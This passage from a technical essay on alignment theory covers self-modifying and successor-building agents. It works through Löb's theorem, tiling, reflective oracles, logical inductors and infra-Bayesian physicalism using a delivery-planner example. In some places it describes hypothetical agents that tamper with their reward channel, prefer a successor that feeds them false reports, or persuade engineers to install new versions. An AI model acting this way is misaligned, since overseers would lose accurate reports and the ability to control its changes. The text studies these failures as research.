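| Probabilities are off by up to ε at each step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 for ε = 0.01 |
| The correct discount factor is γ*, larger than γ | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps over which γ halves a reward's value | 87 out of 100 for γ* = 0.99 |

A constant loss can still be large. The agent in the last row would be roughly indifferent between full reward for only the first week and full reward forever after a week with none. When an agent has several of these faults, the bounds add up, and the growing term for errors of choice eventually dominates. Making the errors random instead of adversarial does not help much. In one simple environment, random errors in the scores still cause a quarter of the worst-case loss.

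### Which assumptions a metacognitive agent meets

A metacognitive agent can improve a lot without rewriting itself in this sense. Everitt and colleagues point out that ordinary learning algorithms do not count as self-modifying, even though their behaviour changes, because one fixed policy maps the whole history to the next action. The same holds for an agent that learns from its computer how to learn faster. Because its core stays the same, the theorems about rewriting do not apply, and dynamic consistency is the relevant test.

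The theorems become relevant if the agent can replace its core. Unlike AIXI, which cannot consider a successor like itself, a metacognitive agent can refer to the successor's program in a hypothesis and form beliefs about the program's output. If it scores those outputs by its present goals, it values the handover in the realistic way. Kosoy's definitions do not require this. If reward were whatever number arrived through the observation channel, the agent would have a motive to tamper with the channel.

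It is harder to classify the errors of a metacognitive agent. A limited planner that overlooks the best route would ordinarily count as an ε-optimiser, whose errors may compound. A metacognitive agent instead represents its limits as uncertainty about what programs output. If it always chose the best action given that uncertainty, all its errors would be errors of belief, which do not compound. This seems to me the most promising feature of the model for stability, but it does not yet guarantee stability.

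The errors of belief may be large. A planner that gives "north" a probability of 0.8 when the program outputs "north" is off by 0.2. If its predictions were that far off at every step, the bound for γ = 0.9 would be 12.9, which exceeds the maximum possible value of 10 and so guarantees nothing. The core also has to do some planning of its own in limited time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects the agent to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour, and an approximation reintroduces errors of choice.

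A regret bound that treated rewriting as an action would exclude the chain of 44 good policies. If the agent earned nothing from evening 45 on, its losses would exceed a bound of 10√T by evening 178. But replacing the core with a bad one is a trap, so the agent would have to test a candidate core on invented evenings before adopting it, as in Kosoy's sketch for other traps. A test of a thousand evenings would not detect a candidate that fails only after that.

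The theorems about rewriting also assume a single probability distribution, but a metacognitive agent uses credal sets for its beliefs about programs. The step-by-step proof requires the agent to rank actions the same way later as it does now. Conditioning each distribution separately can make these rankings differ, as in the urn example, while the infradistribution update keeps them the same. It therefore looks feasible to extend the proof to credal sets, though neither paper includes such an extension.

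Both papers also keep the agent outside its environment and give it a special action for changing itself. An agent that is part of the world has no clear boundary with its environment, so its ordinary actions can change it too. For example, a planner might overheat its own processor or persuade an engineer to install a different version. Tětek and colleagues suspect that, given enough time, an agent in a complex world could modify itself in almost any way through such indirect means.

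Tětek and colleagues also ask whether a metacognitive agent, one that knows about its own errors, would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Such an agent could learn how often and how badly it goes wrong by comparing its past guesses about programs with their outputs. But they note that this knowledge need not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

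## Checking whether the agent can trust a successor's reasoning

The theorems about rewriting assume that the agent can work out how its new policy would act. A planner that hands the vans to a better planner cannot do this. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* illustrates the difficulty by comparing a drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing verification methods to show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general is much harder to check because it will come up with strategies that nobody expected.

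Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, used the term "Vingean principle" for the requirement that an agent judge a smarter successor by abstract reasoning, without calculating each of its actions. They studied *tiling agents*, which approve successors built on the same criterion as themselves, so the design can repeat indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat judging successors as a safety problem, since a system might improve itself until its later versions far surpass both people and the version that approved the first change.

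### Why an agent rejects its own copy

The simplest agent of this kind takes an action only if it finds a proof that the action leads to its goal. The planner's goal G is that the firm never goes bankrupt, and its proofs are in a formal system T, which contains arithmetic and what the planner knows about the business. If it finds no such proof, it leaves the vans in the depot, which is safe in this example.

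Now the planner considers handing the vans to a copy of itself, with the same goal, the same rule and the same T. Write □φ for "T proves φ". From the copy's code, the planner knows that, for every action c,

$$c\ \rightarrow\ \Box(c\rightarrow G)$$

In words, the copy takes action c only if T proves that c leads to G. To approve the handover, the planner has to show that c really does lead to G, so it needs one more step:

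$$\Box(c\rightarrow G)\ \rightarrow\ (c\rightarrow G)$$

This looks harmless, since it says only that a proof in T can be relied on. But *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, puts it out of reach. For any formal system T that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

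So T can establish that a proof of φ would be reliable only if T already proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the added assumption that φ is false. Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, then T′ is consistent. T′ also proves this implication, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

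When φ is "c leads to G", the planner can complete the missing step only for actions it can already prove safe. If the copy might choose any of a thousand routes, depending on orders that have not arrived, the planner needs a thousand proofs before it can hand over control, so it rejects even an exact copy of itself. For a smarter successor, the planner would have to do the successor's thinking in advance.

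The planner faces the same obstacle when it reasons about its own future actions. If it proves tonight that route 7 is safe, it can take route 7 without having to judge whether T is reliable. But it cannot conclude tonight that whatever route it takes tomorrow will be safe, because tomorrow it will again act on proofs in T. The problem remains for agents with limited computing power, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

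In other settings, Löb's theorem helps agents trust each other. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, read each other's code, and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves φ, both agents find a proof and cooperate, so φ is true. T can establish this from their code, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, and the agents cooperate. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a working program by Bárász and colleagues in which some agents of this type cooperate reliably and still cannot be exploited. The argument works because a proof that the agents cooperate causes them to cooperate. It does not carry over to claims that a proof cannot make true, such as the claim that a mountain road is safe.

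### Passing trust down a chain of weaker systems

The planner can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be the weakest system, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the added axioms cover proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

A planner that uses T₃ can complete the missing step for a successor that uses T₂. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs in T₂, and it has an axiom stating that such proofs are reliable. The T₂ planner can then approve one that uses T₁, and so on:

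| Rewrites so far | System in use | Successors the planner can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T₃ | Those that use T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| 1 | T₂ | Those that use T₁ or T₀ |
| 2 | T₁ | Those that use T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | None |

After three rewrites, the planner can still route the vans using its own proofs, but it can never again hand them over to a successor. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred rewrites. Logicians can also define a level above all the numbered ones by combining the axioms of every Tₙ. A planner at that level can choose a successor at any numbered level, say the millionth, but then only a million more rewrites are possible. No system of levels built upwards in this way allows an endless series of rewrites.

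The chain also works against the purpose of a rewrite, because a successor can prove less than the planner that built it, even if its routing code is faster. An agent that expects to improve itself many times would have to ration its rewrites, refusing small improvements to save its remaining levels for larger ones.

### Too much trust

If there were an endless list of systems T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which proved that all the theorems of the next are true, every planner could approve its successor. But this would lead to the *procrastination paradox*.

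The goal is for the firm to replace the brakes on its vans eventually, with no deadline. A new planner takes over every evening. Each planner orders the brakes unless it can prove that someone will order them later if it waits. The planner on evening n uses Tₙ.

Tonight's planner reasons that tomorrow's planner will either order the brakes, which meets the goal, or wait. Tomorrow's planner will wait only if its own system has proved that an order will follow. Tonight's planner trusts that system, so it concludes that the brakes will be ordered in either case. That is the proof it needs to wait, so it waits. Every later planner finds the same proof and also waits, so no planner ever orders the brakes, even though every system on the list proves that one will.

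A single system that fully trusted itself would be even worse, because by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including false ones. A commenter on the forum post *Tiling Agents* asks when an agent's proof that an action achieves the goal implies that the goal is actually achieved, and notes that the paradox rules out a general guarantee. Anyone proposing a design that allows endless handovers must therefore also give a reason to believe what its planners prove.

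The paradox arises only when the goal sets no deadline and waiting loses no value. If the firm has to replace the brakes by evening 100, the planner on that evening cannot rely on a later one, so it orders them. Discounting also prevents the paradox in this example. If an order is worth 1 tonight and 0.9 tomorrow, a planner that maximises value orders the brakes tonight, however much it trusts its successor.

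### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities does not need the certainty that Löb's theorem rules out. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If "T proves φ" is replaced with "the agent gives φ a probability above 0.9", a proof of the theorem would break down where it infers ψ from "φ" and "if φ, then ψ". A formal system that proves both statements also proves ψ, but an agent that gives each a probability of 0.91 may give ψ a probability of only 0.82.

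Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász asked how much such an agent can know about its own probabilities. They showed that some consistent assignment of probabilities P satisfies the following principle for every statement φ and all rational numbers a and b:

$$\text{if } a<P(\varphi)<b,\ \text{then } P\big(a<P(\varphi)<b\big)=1$$

If the planner gives "north" a probability of 0.8, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and within any narrower interval around 0.8. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.8.

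That small gap prevents a contradiction. For example, a sentence like the earlier one about its own price might be true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 1/2. If the agent gave it 0.3, it would be certain that the sentence was true, and if it gave it 0.6, it would be certain that the sentence was false, so neither value is consistent. Exactly 1/2 is consistent because the principle then leaves the agent unsure whether its probability is very slightly lower.

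In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI called this a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent formal language of this strength cannot define truth for its own sentences. Yudkowsky writes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that Christiano brought the idea of a fixed-point argument to a week-long workshop. The argument shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it.

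The principle describes self-knowledge, but trust requires more. An agent could know its own probabilities almost exactly and still have no reason to think that they, or a successor's, are any good. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* reports that many of the difficulties from formal logic carry over to early probabilistic logics, and cites a 2014 working paper by Fallenstein on procrastination. Avoiding Löb's theorem is therefore not enough to make an agent's trust reasonable.

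### Oracles for agents of equal power

A similar fixed point underlies reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that let agents predict others as powerful as themselves. In the simplest case, a program M may toss coins and query an oracle O, and always ends by outputting 0 or 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle's answers must satisfy

$$O(M,p)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } \Pr[M^O=1]>p\\ \text{no} & \text{if } \Pr[M^O=1]<p\\ \text{yes or no, possibly at random} & \text{if } \Pr[M^O=1]=p\end{cases}$$

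Even the contrary agent D cannot make the oracle wrong. Suppose D asks O whether D's probability of going left is above 1/2, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. Always giving the same answer would make O wrong, because D would never go left after a yes and would always go left after a no. But O can answer yes at random half the time. D then goes left with a probability of exactly 1/2, the one case where the definition permits a random answer. Kakutani's theorem, which Kosoy uses for beliefs that refer to themselves, shows that the oracle can answer all such questions consistently at once.

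Unlike AIXI, an agent with a reflective oracle can consider a successor like itself. Its hypotheses can include every environment that a program with access to the oracle could generate. The agent is such a program, so these environments include ones that contain a copy of it, and it can calculate the value of handing over to that copy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle with answers that eventually settle, though nobody can tell in general when a particular answer has settled.

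Kosoy's objection about sharing one oracle still applies. Suppose two people want to meet at the left or right door of a station, and each sends a program to choose. Each program asks an oracle whether the other program is more likely to go right, then goes right if the answer is yes and left otherwise. One possible oracle answers yes to both programs, so both go right. Another answers no to both, so both go left. Each oracle is correct about the programs that query it. But if one program queries the first oracle and the other queries the second, they go to different doors.

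This objection has less force when an agent builds its own successor, since it can give the successor the same oracle. The greater weakness in that case is that the oracle gives the agent the exact probability of each of the successor's actions. The agent therefore never has to do what the Vingean principle requires, which is to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee.

### A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs

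Logical inductors are computable, and they trust their own later beliefs even when they lack the time to compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for any later day f(n), provided a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. The later day can be 2ⁿ, so the inductor on day 100 can place some trust in a version that has run for about 10³⁰ days.

Roughly, if today's inductor supposes that its later self will give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p. Write 𝔼ₙ for the expected value according to the prices on day n. The exact result is

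$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_\delta\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p\big)\big]\ \gtrsim\ p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_\delta\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p\big)\big]$$

Here 𝟏(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The function I_δ is 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it exceeds p by at least δ, and rises linearly in between. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

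Suppose the planner thinks there is an even chance that its later self will give "north" a probability well above 0.8. In the limit, it must give a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the combined statement that this happens and the program outputs "north". If it kept giving the combined statement only 0.3, a trader could buy shares in "north" today for what amounts to 60 cents each, on condition that the later price is above 80 cents, then sell them at that price for a profit of at least 20 cents a share.

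I_δ has to rise gradually because some sentences are about their own later price. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on day f(n) will be below 1/2". If the later price is above 1/2, φ is false, so an inductor that learned only that the price was above 1/2 should disbelieve φ completely. But the later prices of such sentences approach 1/2, where I_δ is close to 0, so both sides of the formula approach 0 and the theorem still holds.

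Like the other guarantees of logical induction, this one has no useful rate of convergence. It also covers only the inductor's own later prices, so trusting a faster program with a different design would require a separate argument.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

A successor with accurate beliefs can still act badly, so the planner also needs a reason to trust what it will do. The successor might correctly predict that the north route will earn 100 and the south route 40, then send the vans south because it prefers long drives. Even if it shares the planner's goal, its choices depend on forecasts for routes it will not take, and logical induction does not guarantee that those forecasts are accurate.

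In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust directly in terms of actions. An agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. A design tiles if the agent trusts its later selves. The definition also covers people deciding whether to rely on an AI system. Demski and colleagues call their theorems "mathematical sketches".

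Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. If o is its observation, π* its policy, p its prior beliefs and u its utility, it chooses

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\big]$$

The expectation uses the prior even after the agent has seen o, so the agent has no need to bind itself in advance. Dai later proposed a version that chooses the whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues give a short proof that this version never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Any policy that involves rewriting has a counterpart that behaves identically without it, and they assume that policies with identical behaviour are worth the same. Under this assumption, an environment can punish an agent for walking east but not for running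 on a particular type of processor. They find the theorem unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its actions has no later decisions to trust.

The original version makes each decision separately, so it can be uncertain about its own later choices. This makes it more realistic but also lets it fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it assigns a probability of 0.2 to choosing green the other time, green has an expected value of 2 dollars and red 4, so it presses red. At the first choice, it would prefer a command that pressed green now and forced green later, which is worth 10 dollars, so an agent with these beliefs does not tile.

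The most informative theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that the agent expects no such failures and that each rewrite fixes its response in exactly one other situation. Suppose the planner can rewrite itself tonight so that it will take action c on Friday. Let â be an action tonight that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the planner, and let a range over all actions tonight that leave it unchanged. In outline, the proof runs

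$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{rewrite}]&=\mathbb{E}[u\mid\hat a\text{ tonight},\ c\text{ on Friday}]\\&\le\max_{a,\,c'}\ \mathbb{E}[u\mid a\text{ tonight},\ c'\text{ on Friday}]\\&\le\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[u\mid a\text{ tonight, and Friday's action is the one the rule picks}]\\&=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[u\mid a\text{ tonight}]\end{aligned}$$

The first line assumes that forcing an action is worth the same as choosing it freely. The second holds because the best pair of actions is at least as good as any other. The third assumes that the planner expects its rule to pick the Friday action in the best pair, and that the planner values this pick at least as highly as the best pair, even without knowing which action the rule will pick. The last line holds because the planner knows that it will follow its rule on Friday. So the rewrite is worth no more than leaving Friday's decision alone.

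The planner in this argument satisfies the Vingean principle because it relies on a general fact about its rule and does not need to foresee Friday's action. But Demski and colleagues point out that the third line is a strong assumption. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Suppose that forcing "north" on Friday is worth 88 to the planner, while letting Friday's planner run the routing program is worth 90 if it makes no calculation errors. If tonight's planner expects such errors to lower that value by more than 2 on average, it will prefer to force "north". For an agent with limited computing power, that expectation may be reasonable.

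A realistic theorem would have to let the agent be uncertain about its own calculations. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction but identify two obstacles: a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent acts on the commitments those beliefs would have recommended. The agent should be able to use what it has since worked out, except when an outcome depends on what it would have done without that knowledge.

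They illustrate the exception with a relative of counterlogical mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin of unknown bias. It asks for 10 dollars on heads, and on tails pays 100 if the agent would have paid. The agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads, and pay when

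$$100(1-h)-10h>0,\quad\text{that is, when } h<\tfrac{10}{11}$$

If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should disregard them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but it is not yet clear how to define this.

The second obstacle is that the inductor has not assigned a probability to any statement long enough to list all the agent's beliefs at a given moment. The agent has to consider all these beliefs to treat that moment of thought as an observation. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also assigns probabilities to statements this long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, with some further conditions, would support a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

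### Whether experience can replace proof

A metacognitive agent could learn about its successor as it would about any other program, by running it on invented test cases. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Kosoy's construction for recursive metalearning would also let the agent consider the hypothesis that the successor's beliefs are true.

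If a candidate passes 3,000 independent tests, the agent can be about 95% confident that the candidate fails on fewer than one evening in a thousand. At that rate, it could still fail three or four times in ten years. To keep the chance of any failure over ten years below 5% with the same confidence, the agent would need about 220,000 tests. The tests would also have to include the rare evenings that random sampling tends to miss.

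Small risks add up when an agent rewrites itself repeatedly. If each handover has a 0.1% chance of producing a ruinous successor, the chance that a thousand handovers all go well is only 37%. This is the best argument for proof, because a valid proof from true assumptions adds no risk. But the assumptions have to describe the world correctly, and logic alone cannot establish physical facts, such as that the processor will not overheat.

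Proof may be most useful for narrower claims. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the system even though it modifies itself. The planner might have to prove that a new version never schedules a driver for more than the legal hours. A proof that the new version will find better routes in a changing city is much harder to imagine. If the program that checks the proofs stays the same, it never has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. It would become one again only if the planner wanted to replace the checker.

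The agent could also learn a general property of the successor without predicting its individual actions. For example, it might learn a simple rule about which roads a successor avoids, even if the successor's routes are too complicated to predict. This would fit the Vingean principle without requiring a proof. This approach works only if the successor's behaviour has regularities simple enough to learn, and nobody has shown that capable successors usually behave this regularly.

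Demski and colleagues note that a permanent change affects infinitely many of the agent's later decisions, but at any time the agent will have seen only finitely many of their consequences. The agent can simulate a candidate successor before making the change, but a simulation is also finite. They therefore expect that realistic tiling theorems for learning agents will have to restrict permanent changes.

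A regret bound for an agent that could rewrite itself would therefore give a different guarantee from tiling. The designer proves the bound, which concerns the reward the agent actually earns, and the agent need not know or believe it. Tiling concerns what the agent prefers according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. A planner that is certain south is always the better route, and that any rewrite would make its design worse, will keep that design forever and lose 60 every evening that north is better. Conversely, a posterior sampler can have low regret and still prefer to replace itself with a version that no longer explores.

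A strong enough regret bound would exclude some of the failures above. If the firm earned less every evening until someone replaced the brakes, a planner that put the job off forever would have losses that grew in proportion to time, which the bound rules out. The bound also rules out handing over to a permanently bad successor. But if the agent cannot tell good successors from bad ones before handing over, and cannot reverse a handover, it faces the same choice as with the unmarked actions A and B, and no regret bound of this kind is possible. To get such a bound, the designer would have to assume that tests can reveal a bad successor in time, or that the agent can always do well enough by keeping its current core.

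## Valuing what happens after the agent is changed or switched off

Proofs and tests can show an agent how a successor will behave, but to choose between successors the agent also needs a goal that depends on that behaviour. Suppose the delivery firm is going to switch the planner off at midnight and lets it choose its replacement. Replacement A will deliver the parcels every evening, and replacement B will leave them in the depot. Either way, the last thing the planner observes is the message "handover complete". If an evening of deliveries is worth 100 and each evening's delay cuts that by a tenth, A is worth 90 + 81 + 72.9 + … = 900, and B is worth nothing.

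Most of the models so far treat reward as part of the agent's observations. Such a planner scores A and B equally, because it observes the same things before midnight and nothing afterwards. It may predict that B will leave the parcels in the depot, but the prediction doesn't affect its score. It would even prefer a third replacement that also delivers nothing but keeps the old planner running on false reports of 100 an evening, since those reports are worth 900 to it. The theorems about self-modification avoid the tie between A and B by assuming that a rewritten agent keeps receiving observations through the same channel, so that the old utility function can score them.

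AIXI can represent its own death, though nobody designed it to. Some programs in its prior stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the shortfall can naturally be interpreted as the agent's estimate of the probability of its death. If the only possible observations are "north" and "south", and AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is its estimated chance of observing nothing more.

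That 0.1 adds nothing to the sum of rewards, so death counts as a reward of 0 from then on. How bad death is therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. It has the lowest possible value if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the highest if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. On both scales, A and B are equally good after midnight.

The difficulty also arises when no retirement is planned. The forum post *You Only Get One Shot* describes an actor that exists for a single moment and acts once. On this view, updating one's memory is a kind of self-modification, which is in turn a kind of successor engineering. An agent that plans tonight and again tomorrow therefore has a successor tomorrow, even if nobody rewrites it.

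### Rewards the agent cannot see

The obvious remedy is to define reward on the state of the world, for example as the number of parcels that reach their customers, whether or not anyone reports it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the number of people with malaria as another quantity that an agent might value without observing it. A designer could try to turn such a utility function u into one on observations by averaging over the states s that an observation o leaves possible:

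$$u'(o)=\mathbb{E}[u(s)\mid o]$$

Kosoy finds three faults in this. First, learning requires assumptions about the utility function, and assumptions that are natural for u may make little sense for u′. Second, a performance guarantee for u′ need not imply one for u, because the average is taken over different possible worlds, while the guarantee should hold in the actual one. Third, agents with different sensors have different sets of observations and no natural common prior over them. If the planner receives order lists and its replacement receives traffic camera footage, a designer who defines goals on observations cannot state that the two have the same goal.

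Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) makes the second fault precise. Averaging preserves the expected utility of every policy but can change its regret. Suppose people live in only one of two villages, and a planner has no idea which. Every evening the planner sends a van of food to one of them, and the driver leaves the food by the road without learning whether anyone lives there. A delivery is worth 1 if it goes to the inhabited village and 0 otherwise. Under the averaged reward, every policy earns 0.5 an evening, so none has any regret. Under the real reward, a policy that knew the right village would earn 1 an evening, so the planner falls short by an average of 0.5 every evening, forever.

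Kosoy proved a regret bound for rewards that an agent does not perceive but can estimate by an experiment, which may itself reduce the agent's reward. If the planner can send a driver to look for inhabitants, it loses 3 points once, compared with about 500 over a thousand evenings of guessing.

The planner cannot run such an experiment after midnight. It can watch A and B during trial evenings, see what happens when the firm switches off other planners, and run the replacements' programs on invented orders. To apply what it learns to events after midnight, it needs a hypothesis in which the city works the same way before and after midnight. A rival hypothesis, in which every parcel vanishes once the planner stops, fits all the evidence the planner will ever have. The planner can disfavor the rival only through its prior, by giving it less weight because it is more complicated.

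If the planner's hypotheses are about its own observations, its prior may barely favour those on which the laws of physics stay the same after it is switched off. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) consider an agent whose camera image goes black because someone has thrown a towel over the camera. (Appel also writes as Diffractor.) "Every pixel is black" is a short description, so a hypothesis on which the laws of physics change when the image goes black is only slightly longer than the ordinary one. If the exception takes 20 bits, AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. The same exception would take far more bits in a description of the physical world, which would have to specify the camera, a complicated arrangement of matter with no special place in the laws of physics. The agent's last observation is about as easy to single out as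 a black image, so an observation-based prior is also a poor guide to the world without the agent.

Kosoy and Appel describe how someone else could exploit this. An agent defined by its observations needs a *bridge rule*, which translates the physical state of a world into what the agent sees. A hypothetical being in another universe could simulate the planner's surroundings so that this rule is very short. A planner that favours simple hypotheses might then become confident that it is in the simulation and make an irreversible choice that suits the simulator, such as handing the vans to B.

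### Which programs the world runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world. A hypothesis in this theory has a set Φ of possible physical states and a joint belief about those states and the computational universes in Γ:

$$\Theta\in\Box(\Gamma\times\Phi)$$

The physical states need not be defined in terms of the agent, its actions or its observations. They can be arrangements of particles in one hypothesis and of quantum fields in another, so an agent with values defined on Φ would not know what to want after it switched hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel therefore assign value to the computations the world runs, which the agent can describe in the same terms under any physical hypothesis.

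A construction called the *bridge transform* identifies those computations. Suppose either A or B controls the vans tomorrow, and each program outputs N for north or S for south. If the planner knows neither output, Γ has four members, NN, NS, SN and SS, with A's output first. On the hypothesis that the world runs A, the vans go wherever A sends them, so if they go north, the true universe must be NN or NS. The physical state has then fixed A's output and left B's open. On the hypothesis that the world runs B, if the vans go north, the true universe must be NN or SN, so the state has fixed B's output.

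The bridge transform adds to each outcome a set α, the computational universes that physical facts leave open. An outcome is now a triple (y, α, φ), where y is the true universe and φ the physical state. The transform allows every distribution θ over such triples that meets two conditions. The true universe must belong to α, and θ must satisfy

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\ \in\ \Theta\qquad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

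From right to left, the function s replaces the true universe with another, χ discards the cases where the new universe lies outside α, and pr deletes α. The result must still be something the original belief Θ allows. This means that changing the output of a program the world has not run must not contradict the physics.

Under the hypothesis that the world runs A, the triple (NS, {NN, NS}, north) passes, because A's output and the vans' direction would still agree if NS were changed to NN. The triple (NS, {NS, SS}, north) fails, because changing NS to SS would make A output south while the vans go north.

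The method also handles unreliable connections. Suppose A is the only program in question, and the vans go north on 90% of evenings if A outputs N and on 30% if it outputs S. Kosoy and Appel proved that the world then runs A with a probability of at least the difference, 0.6. The vans behave as if a switch followed A's output on 60% of evenings and sent them north on 75% of the rest, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if A outputs N and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if it outputs S.

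The construction depends on credal sets. A Bayesian with a single distribution might give each of A's two outputs a probability of 0.5. Even if A has no effect on anything, changing every S to N would raise the probability of N to 1, which that distribution does not allow. Under the transform, more or less every program would therefore count as always running. Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, when someone who already knows the sum can only say yes.

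### The agent's own program

Let G be the planner's code, and G(h) the program that computes the planner's action after the history h. These programs are in Γ, so the bridge transform also determines the histories on which the world runs G. The planner exists tonight if the world runs G on tonight's history. From midnight on, the world runs A or B instead of G. A hypothesis can contain one copy of the planner, several or none, and it needs no bridge rule to locate them. Kosoy and Appel expect this to make the simulator's attack weaker, though still possible.

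To judge a policy π, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which G acts as π prescribes, and takes the worst expected loss among them:

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta),\ G\text{ follows }\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(y,\alpha)\big]$$

Here Br(Θ) is the result of the bridge transform, and a smaller loss L is better. G must follow π only on real histories, in which the world has already run G at every earlier step. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for copies with fabricated memories, so it would have to doubt its own memory and could not learn. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

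The loss can now depend on what happens after midnight. On their account, an agent that wanted diamonds would value the running of computations that simulate a physics in which diamonds exist. Similarly, let V be the computation of a city in which the parcels arrive, and let the planner's loss be 0 if the world runs V and 1 if it does not. If G outputs "choose A", the city goes on to run V, and the loss is 0. If G outputs "choose B", nothing guarantees that the world runs V, so the worst-case loss is 1. The planner therefore chooses A, even though the world will never run G again. It also no longer gains anything from false reports, because they don't make any parcels arrive.

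V would be hard to write down in practice. The planner needs a theory of cities and parcels in which to define it, and the 2021 article leaves open how to handle a theory that involves chance.

### Why more computation had to be better

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it does not, because a closer look at small physical details might always reveal that something in them depends on the program. This is harmless when the planner wants the world to run V, but not when it wants to prevent a program from running. Let W be the computation of a city in which the vans injure people, with a loss of 1 if the world runs W and 0.2 if it does not. Whatever the planner does, the transform cannot rule out that W runs somewhere, so the worst-case loss is always 1 and the planner would ignore W when choosing a replacement.

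The only losses that can guide such an agent are therefore those that never rise when the world runs more. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. In symbols,

$$\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\ \Rightarrow\ L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha')$$

because a smaller α means that physical facts have fixed more outputs.

Kosoy explained the principle to a reader using the example of an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. The agent's program may run in the red room, the green room, both or neither. The principle requires the loss to be greatest when the program runs in neither room and smallest when it runs in both. The agent may consider the red room barely better than not existing, but it cannot consider the room worse.

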